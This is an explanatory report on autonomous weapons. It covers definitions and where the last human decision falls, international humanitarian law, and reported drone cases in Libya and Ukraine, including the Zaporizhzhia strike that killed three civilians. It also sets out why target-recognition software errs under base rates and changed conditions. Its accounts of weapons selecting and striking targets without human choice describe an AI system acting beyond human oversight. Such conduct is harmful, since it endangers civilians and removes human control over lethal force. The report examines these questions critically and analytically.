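# Robots that carry out missions against a target with little human supervision: control, accountability and assurance

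## What is an autonomous mission, and why does having a target matter?

An autonomous mission is an assignment that a robot carries out by choosing its own steps. A person sets a goal, an area and a time limit, then activates the robot, and its software turns sensor readings into movement and action without further instructions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, similarly defines all autonomous robots as ones that operate without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment. Both mapping drones and armed drones can fit this definition.

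In war, a mission's goal may be to find and destroy an object. Drones get most of the attention, but engineers can build autonomy into any weapon, including missiles and bombs, as the ICRC's Laurent Gisel pointed out in an AFP interview, *Robots tueurs* (2026). Some autonomous weapons are decades old, such as warship defences that detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. Gisel worries more about newer offensive weapons that search for targets, such as munitions that circle until they detect an enemy radar and then dive on it.

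Suppose an operator sends an armed drone to a four-square-kilometre area for 20 minutes to find and attack armoured vehicles. The area contains 200 objects that resemble vehicles, of which 2 are real targets and the rest are things like cars, tractors and wrecks. If the drone inspects every object once, it has an average of six seconds for each, including travel. The operator knows the area and the kind of target, but not which objects the software will pick or when.

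### Autonomy belongs to functions

The drone's mission consists of several tasks. Navigation is getting to the area and staying inside it. Search is sweeping sensors over the ground and registering objects that might be vehicles, and identification is sorting the armoured vehicles from the rest. Selection is choosing one particular object as the target, and engagement is using force against it. Engineers can automate any of these tasks and leave the others to a person. If a drone flies itself to a map coordinate and waits there for a human to look through its camera, only its navigation is autonomous.

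The phrase "autonomous drone" means little unless the writer also says which functions the software performs. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026), two philosophers who work on military technology, use a military breakdown of an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and say that a definition should address each function separately. The order in which person and software act also matters to them. They are much less troubled by software that tracks an object a person has already identified than by software that finds the object and then hands the tracking to a person, although both systems share the work between human and machine.

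They also distinguish the engineer's sense of "autonomy" from the philosopher's. In moral philosophy, an autonomous being makes choices and can answer for them. An autonomous machine, on their account, merely carries out processes, without anyone directing it at that moment, to pursue a mission that a human set.

### The American and the Red Cross definitions

Most of the debate uses one of two definitions. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

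Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank or a general class of target is not. The operator of the invented drone named a class, armoured vehicles, so the drone is an autonomous weapon in the American sense, however carefully the operator drew the box on the map. This classification matters because, with some exceptions, senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them.

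The definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) has the same core but describes the mechanism in more detail. After a person activates the weapon, it uses force when its sensor readings, such as heat, shape, speed or sound, match a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, the outline and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition excludes software that only navigates, locks on to a target someone has already defined, or advises a human who decides.

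Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the ICRC's definition, because someone lays it and whatever later steps on it sets it off. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. Lundgren and Wood argue that a category that includes both landmines and missile-armed drones is too broad for most purposes, and they suggest adding terms to a broad base definition as each case requires. Stricter definitions also have problems. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on wording that describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator's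 intervention. Lundgren and Wood object that this still includes weapons built only to hit equipment, since falling debris can kill.

The American and Red Cross definitions are broad, but this does little harm for questions of safety. Under both, a system counts as autonomous once a person no longer chooses the particular object, which is also when the risk of hitting the wrong one passes from the person to the machine.

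### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists and officials often describe the same differences in terms of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these terms to the categories of Directive 3000.09. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon is semi-autonomous and engages only targets an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without that supervision.

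Other writers use the labels differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous, and gives as an example a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a human has selected. On the Congressional Research Service's mapping, that rifle has a human *in* the loop. The entry classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone as "out of the loop", because the gun selects and engages targets on its own once someone has switched it on. It does so even though a commander can switch the gun off, which by itself would suggest "on the loop".

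To avoid confusion, we can ask whether a person selected the particular object and whether a person could still stop the attack in time. Gisel told AFP that the crews of warships with automatic missile defence supervise the system but do not approve each strike. These crews are "on the loop", but they do not select the particular objects that the system attacks.

### Where the last human decision falls

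Three ways of using a drone against a vehicle show how far a person's last decision can move away from the moment of impact.

| | Remote piloting | Terminal guidance | Search-and-attack mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and identification | Person | Person | Software |
| Selection of the object | Person | Person | Software |
| Final approach | Person steers | Software steers | Software steers |
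| Last decision a person must make | Seconds before impact | When marking the object | At activation |
| What that decision covers | This object, now | This object, shortly | Any matching object in the area until time runs out |

In remote piloting, the operator watches a video feed, chooses a vehicle and steers the drone into it. As long as the radio link holds, the operator can steer the drone away at the last moment if a child appears beside the vehicle.

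In terminal guidance, the operator marks an object on the screen, and software keeps it in view and steers the weapon towards it over the last stretch. This is useful when the link is likely to fail near the target, but the operator may be unable to call off the attack after marking the object. Because a person picked the object, the weapon is not autonomous under either definition.

The boundary on this side is not sharp, because the Department of Defense also classes as semi-autonomous some homing munitions that lock on only after launch, when no one may be watching. The crew must use tactics that maximise the probability that the only targets in the sensor's view when it switches on are ones an operator selected. Whether such a munition is semi-autonomous therefore depends on where it is used as well as how it works. If the only ship in the area is an enemy ship, the operator has in effect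 chosen it. If someone fired the same kind of munition into the invented area with its 200 objects, the seeker would be choosing among them.

In a search-and-attack mission, people choose the area and the kind of target, and the software picks the object. The invented drone works this way. Its operator's last required decision may come almost 20 minutes before the strike, and that decision has to cover all 200 objects, since any of them might produce a match. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, because humans must make the legal judgements and nobody is certain to make one later, though it acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. On its reading, the person who launches the weapon must be satisfied in advance about every strike that could follow, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

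### What a target changes

For a delivery drone or a driverless car, striking anything is an accident. Engineers can lower the risk with rules that apply to every object alike, such as keeping a distance or slowing down when the picture is unclear. A weapon does harm on purpose, so the safety question becomes whether it strikes the wrong object. In the invented area, an explosion is the intended result if it hits one of 2 objects and a disaster if it hits any of the other 198. The Department of Defense uses the term *unintended engagement* for force that strikes a person or thing the weapon's commanders or operators never meant to attack. The term also covers unacceptable damage around a legitimate target.

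A drone that never fired would have no unintended engagements, but it would be useless. The department therefore defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The definition gives no number for "acceptable". Making a drone more hesitant to reduce wrong strikes also prevents some right ones, so someone has to decide how many right strikes to give up to avoid a wrong one.

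An armed machine also faces an opponent who gains from its mistakes, whereas few people on the road gain from those of a driverless car. In war the enemy may jam a weapon (drown its radio or navigation signals in noise), spoof it (feed it false signals) or set out decoys. The department lists all three as causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. The ICRC concludes that such weapons are "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict than in peacetime conditions. A good record on a test range without such interference is therefore weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in battle, because an enemy who finds a weakness will try to exploit it again.

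A self-driving car can pull over when its system is uncertain, and a survey drone can usually land, but what counts as a safe state for a weapon depends on the weapon and the situation. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon which cannot finish an engagement within its intended time, area and other limits either terminate the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. Jamming may make the operator unreachable. Terminating is safer than a blind strike, but it leaves an explosive charge in the air that has to come down somewhere, perhaps where a civilian will find it. The ICRC therefore wants rules that require self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. A ship's missile defence poses the opposite danger, because shutting it off in mid-attack leaves the crew exposed to the missile.

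### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also considers the main ones customary law, which binds states through general practice.

*Distinction* requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. An object qualifies as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and armoured personnel carriers generally qualify by their nature. A civilian lorry requisitioned to move soldiers qualifies only while it is used that way, and a target profile based on shape cannot detect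 when that use ends. Combatants who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves are also protected from attack.

The ICRC would for this reason restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The invented drone, which targets armoured vehicles, nominally meets that restriction, but launching it could still be unlawful. The ICRC holds that activating such a weapon against a type of troop carrier amounts to an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The lawfulness of the mission would then depend on how the software handles the other 198 objects and what the operator knows about that. The ICRC, which is campaigning for a new treaty, reads the existing law strictly, while the American standard of "acceptable levels" of unintended engagement is based on the premise that some risk of error remains.

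*Proportionality* concerns harm to civilians who are not the target. The law forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Some civilian harm is allowed, and the attacker must judge beforehand whether the foreseeable harm would be excessive. A pilot can see whether a tank is standing alone in a field or parked against an apartment block and judge the attack accordingly, but the operator of the invented drone has to weigh both cases at launch, without knowing which one the drone will meet.

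*Precautions in attack* oblige combatants to take all feasible steps to minimise harm to civilians and to warn them of the risks, according to Lundgren and Wood. A remote pilot can take some of those steps, such as a second look, in the final seconds. In an unsupervised search-and-attack mission, people must take all their steps before launch: checking who is in the area, choosing an hour when fewer people are about, setting a smaller search area and setting a shorter time limit. The time limit matters even when the target profile is perfect, because a fighter can surrender or fall wounded between activation and firing, as Gisel reminded AFP. The law protects that person from then on, whether or not the sensor data has changed.

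## Where have machines attacked without a person picking the target?

For decades, machines at sea have attacked targets that no person picked, and nobody disputes this. One example is the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships automatically. On land, Israel's Iron Dome can intercept rockets in much the same way. Crews accept such systems because a missile leaves them only seconds to react, and because few other things fly straight at a ship at that speed. Air defences still make mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft.

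Radar-seeking loitering munitions, such as the Israeli-made Harpy, fly to an area and search for a target. The person who launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will find. Its target profile is narrow, though, because tractors and buses do not emit signals like those of an air-defence radar.

Manufacturers advertise these weapons and armies buy them openly, so there is little doubt about what they do. The record is much thinner for drones that use a camera to search for ordinary targets such as vehicles, fuel tanks or people. It consists mainly of one sentence in a UN report, one manufacturer's story and one wartime forensic investigation.

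### The ordinary case in Ukraine

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine do not choose their targets. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russia and Ukraine have both flown drones with machine vision for two years. Normally the software guides the drone only in the final stage of an attack, which soldiers call "last-mile autonomy", and it stays locked on the target even after jamming has cut the radio link. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, neither army has used machine vision at scale outside this final stage.

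The available figures come from sources with a commercial interest or a record to defend. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that its forces were making ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the beginning of 2026. The Hindustan Times report of the claim gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 50 strikes to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. The claim also counts hits rather than the share of drones that hit, so some of the rise may come from launching more drones.

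In tests that month, the ministry required each drone to detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, then hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. The ministry said that a human decides to use the technology. That is also true when a person launches a search-and-attack mission, so it doesn't settle the more important question of whether a person picks the vehicle. A test with a single vehicle in view would show little about that.

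The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a module that adds target-lock to other makers' drones. It says the module costs from $150, makes a drone 10% to 20% more expensive and raises hit rates two to five times. If so, the cost of each hit falls by 40% to 78%. These are the vendor's own figures, but even a 40% saving would give an army good reason to put the module on every drone it has.

Percentages of automation can also mislead. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a system that automates 95% of the work of intercepting a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* (2026) reports his explanation that the operator watches the targets move, selects one and orders the strike, and the interceptor does the rest. The remaining 5%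 includes the choice of target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. Automating that choice would make it autonomous but barely change the percentage.

The Hindustan Times notes that a drone with last-mile autonomy can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses its own target. They differ in their software and in what a person did before the strike, and a witness on the ground cannot see either.

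### Libya, 2020

The claim that a drone had attacked people on its own first spread widely in 2021, after a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The Panel was investigating breaches of the UN arms embargo and described the fighting in passing. In late March 2020, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli went on the offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The Panel wrote that larger combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating units. The Kargu-2 is a small explosive drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. The Panel added that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link, a "fire, forget and find" capability.

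The Panel's sentence joins the two kinds of weapon with "or", so it would be true even if piloted drones had made every one of those attacks. In its next paragraph the Panel writes that both kinds harassed the retreating troops, so it evidently believed that the Kargu-2 was used in combat. But a person can also fly a Kargu-2 by remote control, and its presence in a battle does not show which mode it was in. In an attack without a data link, the weapon could also be guiding itself to a target that someone had already marked. Only the word "find" implies that the weapon searched for a target. The two paragraphs give no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2.

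The Panel had little means of learning more. Its account of the fighting relied on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, its own analysis and social media commentary. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, on the French site Theatrum Belli, notes that war and the pandemic had kept the investigators mostly at a distance, and questions how anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic. Searchers did find the remnants of one Kargu-2, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. The wreck proves that somebody brought the drone to Libya, which was what the Panel needed to know for an embargo case, but not that software chose what the drone attacked.

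Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said the incident would be a first "if confirmed". The Panel's account does not confirm it.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told the magazine New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that a team launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, which flew between three and five kilometres over about ten minutes. The drones then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets and attacked them with no connection to any operator. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said. He described the trial as a one-off that his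 side never put into wider use.

No footage shows the drones striking anything. The team later surveyed the area with piloted drones and counted losses of "a couple of soldiers, one truck". They inferred that the ten quadcopters had caused these losses, though many other weapons on that front could have done so. The losses would account for at most a few of the ten drones, and in SOFX's account, Kokhanovskyy did not say what happened to the others. Because nobody saw the attacks, nobody could tell whether any drones hit the wrong target.

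Even the date of the test is uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around mid-2024, while Kokhanovskyy placed it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and its defence ministry declined to comment. Ukrainian rules require a person to verify a target before a strike. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in drones that need no pilot, and he said that he would love to work without that restriction. But he was admitting to something his government officially forbids, at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, so he seems unlikely to have invented it. His account is plausible, but it rests almost entirely on his word.

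If he is right, the target profile was extremely broad, because a search for "everything" in an area does not distinguish a soldier from a medic or a fighter from a man who has surrendered. Any protection civilians had came from the choice of area before launch.

The flight instructor Roman Svitan describes the mode differently in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. He says that "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses its link, and that it activates only well beyond Ukrainian positions so that it does not endanger friendly troops. If so, enemy jamming could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one at a moment that nobody on the Ukrainian side had chosen. The distance restriction would not protect civilians still living beyond the front line.

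### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented case is a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August 2026, relying on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type.

According to the Hindustan Times's account of the findings, operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for reaching an operator, and none was transmitting. One drone's software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks its developers had trained it to recognise. Instead of reaching them, the drone flew into the side of an apartment block and blew up close to where people had taken shelter. Three people died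 of their injuries: Roman Karpiy, 48, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting. Ukraine's state news agency had at first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India (2026).

Accounts differ on what the drone hit. Meduza writes that Russian drones attacked the station, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the drone exploded near it. The Hindustan Times and *Rosja testuje nową broń AI*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, say the drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building. An interviewee in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), apparently speaking of the same strike, said the drone hit a person at the station.

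The more detailed accounts suggest that the drone flew into a wall on its way to the propane tanks, rather than failing at recognition and mistaking a person or a building for a target. If so, its software may have selected what its developers wanted, and three people died because the drone could not fly clear of a building. Better recognition would not have saved anyone in that case, and a direct hit on the tanks, in a residential area, might have killed more people.

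#### How investigators concluded that no one was steering

The missing antennas and the radio silence show that nobody was piloting the drone at the end, but not that it chose a target. A drone without a link could follow a programmed route to a fixed point, as Rzeczpospolita notes, and cruise missiles work this way.

Investigators also found that Molniya drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that sell from $249 to students and start-ups. Nvidia confirmed to the newspaper that a photographed module was its product, and said that it designs the modules for civilian use and does not sell them in Russia. A Jetson can run software that selects targets, but it can equally well run terminal guidance or navigation software that compares the ground below with stored pictures. Finding one therefore shows only that the drone had enough computing power to select targets, not that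 it did so.

The case that the drone was autonomous therefore depends on its software. Ukrainian officials said that the module was unencrypted, so specialists could read it. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of object the developers had trained it to recognise and attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to the newspaper as a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

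Ukrainian officials say they read the module from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but Meduza notes that the drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. The reporters saw two other drones, which Rzeczpospolita says had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Outside journalists can therefore confirm that drones of this type carry the computers, but the reading of the code, and its link to the drone that killed three people, come only from Ukraine, a party to the war. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she said this would be so if the findings are confirmed.

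Ukraine has an obvious interest in making the accusation, but the evidence is much stronger than for Libya or Bakhmut because others have photographed the objects and a neutral laboratory could in principle examine the code. The software probably chose the final target, though no one has independently established this.

### Did the operators choose the target?

One could say that the operators chose the target when they sent the drones towards a particular petrol station, and that the software only decided which part of it to hit. This fits Meduza's description, in which an operator programs the drone to fly towards a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the drone picks the tanks on approach. The American directive's category of a "specific target group" also supports this reading, since the propane tanks at one named station resemble its example of a particular enemy tank formation.

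The Hindustan Times interprets the same facts the opposite way, reporting that the operators sent the drone to an area without marking a target and left it to find something that matched a category. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is enough to make the weapon autonomous under the Red Cross definition, because a match between the camera image and a stored profile triggered the attack, and the operators did not know which object would match.

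How far the operators picked the target depends largely on whether the software would have attacked similar tanks elsewhere, such as propane tanks behind a workshop two streets away, if the drone had drifted off course. If its code allowed attacks only at the station, the operators' choice still limited what it could hit. If it would have struck any tank it recognised, only its navigation kept its attack at the station, and navigation can fail. The number of matching objects the camera could see on the approach also matters. Neither point is clear from Meduza's summary of the evidence.

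The strike is therefore autonomous under the Red Cross definition and debatable under the American one, which makes it a more borderline case than a headline about a drone picking its own target would suggest. Under either definition, people chose to send explosive drones at a petrol station in a city, however a court might judge their responsibility for the deaths.

### Trials on both sides

Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* (2026) dates the Russian trials in Zaporizhzhia from May to July, and Rzeczpospolita reports that local services counted petrol stations, fuel distributors and propane tanks among the targets. Ukrainian intelligence says it has also found Jetson modules in the V2U attack drone, in a variant of the Shahed and in the S-71M cruise missile. These finds are weaker evidence, because the same computer can be used in a drone that never chooses its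 own target.

Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, told The Times that Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said that the machines had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and had killed no civilians. His claim that the attacks took place deserves some weight, because he was describing his own side and because it is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official insistence on human verification. His claim that no civilians died is harder to credit. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and Ukrainian investigators cannot inspect strike sites in occupied territory.

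As of October 2026, the LB.ua interviewee thought it was still hard to speak of mass use by Russia, though he admitted he did not have the full picture. He said Ukraine learns of a new Russian device every two or three weeks, when one comes down intact or fails to explode and specialists can take it apart. He expected Russia to scale up quickly once it had a reliable system. Investigators would then have less evidence, because a drone that explodes on its target leaves little code to read and Russia could start encrypting the modules.

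## How does the machine choose a target, and how does it go wrong?

Ukrainian officials say that the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer held code for recognising particular kinds of object. Recognition is one of several steps by which the software turns a stream of sensor readings into a decision to strike, and each step works on the output of the one before. The invented drone, which has 20 minutes to find 2 armoured vehicles among 200 objects, goes through all of these steps.

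### From sensor reading to strike

The machine first senses the scene with a camera, thermal imager or radar, which records it as an array of numbers. Distance, rain and darkness all degrade this record, and the sensor's own electronics can too. Some thermal cameras adjust their contrast automatically, and *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a comparison of programs that detect drones in thermal images, describes targets that went undetected after a change in contrast.

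The next stage is detection, in which the software marks the parts of the image that may contain something of interest, usually by drawing rectangles around them. Classification then assigns each marked object to a category. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on synthetic aperture radar (radar that builds up detailed pictures of the ground), treats these as the two key stages of target recognition. The classifier never receives an object that the detector misses, and it receives only part of a vehicle when the rectangle is badly placed. When Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on military vehicles in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, some rectangles left out the gun barrel. This is unsurprising, since the software had learned from civilian images that contained no tanks.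 Without the barrel, the classifier lacks one of the features that best separate a tank from a bulldozer.

The classifier compares the object with the target profile. For a radar-seeking weapon, an engineer can define the profile as a set of signal characteristics. For a drone with a camera, the profile is whatever pattern a neural network has extracted from its training images, often thousands for a category as broad as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The pattern may include features unrelated to the target. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, point out that MSTAR, the 1990s set of radar images that most researchers in the field still use, shows vehicles on flat grassland, with a spurious correlation between the vehicle and its background. Programs score close to 99% on MSTAR,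 but some may do so partly by recognising the background.

Tracking links detections in successive frames so that the drone follows one object as both move. If two vehicles pass close to each other, the tracker may mistake one for the other, and a drone that correctly classified a troop carrier could then follow a bus.

The classifier outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and the drone attacks when the score passes a decision threshold that people set before launch. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms but fewer missed targets. The last step, action, can fail even if all the others succeed, as probably happened in Zaporizhzhia.

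Small losses add up across the stages of targeting. If the detector marks 98% of armoured vehicles, the classifier accepts 98% of those and the tracker holds on to 99% of the accepted vehicles, the drone can attack only about 95% of the vehicles it passes. Where a general AI model also plans the mission, errors can start earlier, in the choice of where to search.

### Why half the alarms can be wrong

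Suppose that the invented drone detects 95% of real targets and wrongly classifies 1% of non-targets as targets (its false alarm rate). On average, the 2 armoured vehicles then produce 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct alarms, and the other 198 objects produce 198 × 0.01 = 1.98 false ones. About half of all alarms are wrong, although the software classifies about 99% of the objects correctly.

This happens because the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects in the area, is low. Even a small error rate on the other objects then produces as many false alarms as correct ones. The table shows how the result changes with different numbers.

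| Real targets / other objects | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 198 | 95% | 1% | 1.9 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 2 / 198 | 95% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 9% |
| 2 / 198 | 70% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 12% |
| 20 / 180 | 95% | 1% | 19 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0 / 200 | 95% | 1% | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its previous level reduces the share of alarms that are wrong to about 9%. If developers do this by raising the threshold, however, the drone will also miss more real targets, as in the third row, where it finds only 70% of them. For only 1% of alarms to be wrong while the drone still detects 95% of targets, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and showing that a system achieves this takes tens of thousands of trials.

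The last two rows show the same software in different places. It does fairly well where there is a column of 20 armoured vehicles. In an area the vehicles have left, any alarm is false, and there is an 87% chance of at least one. An operator working from hour-old intelligence may not know which of the two the drone is flying into.

A drone with a single warhead strikes only once, so its chance of hitting a wrong object differs slightly from the share of alarms that are wrong. For the first row, if the drone meets the objects in random order and attacks the first that sets off an alarm, it hits a wrong one about 44% of the time.

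The calculation counts one classification per object, but a camera takes many frames of each object. If every frame carried an independent 1% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one in ten frames would be almost 10%. Engineers can avoid this by requiring the same classification in several frames before the drone acts. That removes random errors, such as those caused by a flicker of sunlight, but it doesn't help when a tractor resembles a troop carrier in every frame.

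### Recognition under changed conditions

The error rates also depend on where the drone flies. Recognition software works best on images that resemble the ones it learned from, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways new images can differ from those. In a label shift, the mix of categories changes but each category looks the same as before, as when the armoured vehicles leave the area. In a covariate shift, the inputs themselves change, for example because of the weather. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists street layout, vehicle types, lighting, resolution and camera angle among the changes that worsen the detection of vehicles from the air.

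Measured accuracy can fall sharply when test conditions differ from training conditions. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, flew a radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain and collected 194,324 images. They then tested ten methods of identifying the vehicle type. When the training and test images came from the same mix of conditions, the best method was right 96.4% of the time. When the same method was trained only on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images from city streets, a factory and woodland, it was right 19.5% of the time. On the woodland images it was right 2.7% of the time, barely better than guessing among 40 types.

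A different method did best in the unfamiliar terrain, scoring 33.6%, although it had scored only 89.1% in the matched test. An army that chose a program by the matched test would therefore have picked the wrong one for the woods. Viewing angle also mattered. When the training images showed vehicles from only a sixth of compass directions, no method got more than 29.0% right from the remaining directions. Changing the radar frequency band mattered much less, and the best method still scored 89.2%.

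These results are somewhat less serious than they look, because naming one of 40 vehicle types is harder than telling a tank from a tractor, and confusing two small cars would harm nobody. The methods also had fewer training images in the terrain test (19,584 against 68,091), but that explains only a small part of the fall. In another matched test, with 50 vehicle types and only 18,071 training images, the method that fell to 19.5% got 85.2% right.

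Simulated weather also makes camera images harder to classify. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models, which match pictures to text, on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. Grey marks imitating rain, snow or the bars of a fence covered growing shares of each picture. One model classified 81.0% of the clean pictures correctly. With about 80% of the picture covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points with bars and 60.2 points with rain, probably because bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, whereas rain breaks up every part.

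They also gave another model a little extra training, on 16 pictures of each vehicle type, and its accuracy on clean pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. Its robustness score for snow, which is its average accuracy over all levels of snow divided by its accuracy on clean pictures, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. This implies that its average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30% to about 32%. The snow was artificial, the average includes pictures that snow covers completely, and the team ran each test once, but a buyer who saw only the rise to 88.0% would expect far too much of the model in winter.

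Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of ready-made detection models on 3,316 frames of unreleased real footage of people, cars and armoured vehicles, filmed in France and Norway. They scored the models by average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are right. The best score was 29.3%. On small objects filmed from the air, which are mostly what a search drone films from a distance, no model reached 10% on a stricter version of the score that also measures how accurately the models draw rectangles around objects. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the models' results on footage from the air but worsened them on footage from the ground.

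None of these models had been trained on military images, and average precision is not an error rate. The figures describe what a drone maker gets from free software and civilian pictures, and an army with its own image collection should do better. How much better depends on the variety of the images as well as their number. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) questions a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software was trained on more than 800,000 frames, because at cinema or computer frame rates these would make less than ten hours of film. Carefully chosen stills can vary far more than ten hours of film, so the comparison doesn't prove much. The frames would be reassuring if they covered woodland, snow and unfamiliar angles, but much less so if most showed tanks on a test range.

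Larger models do not reliably solve the problem. They generally coped better with rain and snow in van Woerden and colleagues' test, but *SULAND v2* (2026), which compares programs for spotting landmines on the ground, found that larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy in new surroundings. Local images help more predictably. Fang and colleagues used them to improve detection in new places by 4% to 23% over software trained only on the original places. But this takes time and images of the new area, which an army on the move may not have.

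The decision threshold does not always catch these failures, because scores may not drop enough in unfamiliar conditions to make the drone hold its fire. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that, in tests at sea, a radar detector could give high confidence scores to wrong answers when the pattern of echoes from the waves changed. A threshold that suited the old conditions would then let the errors through. The paper's own method, which statistically compares the new data with the old, estimated the true error rate much better.

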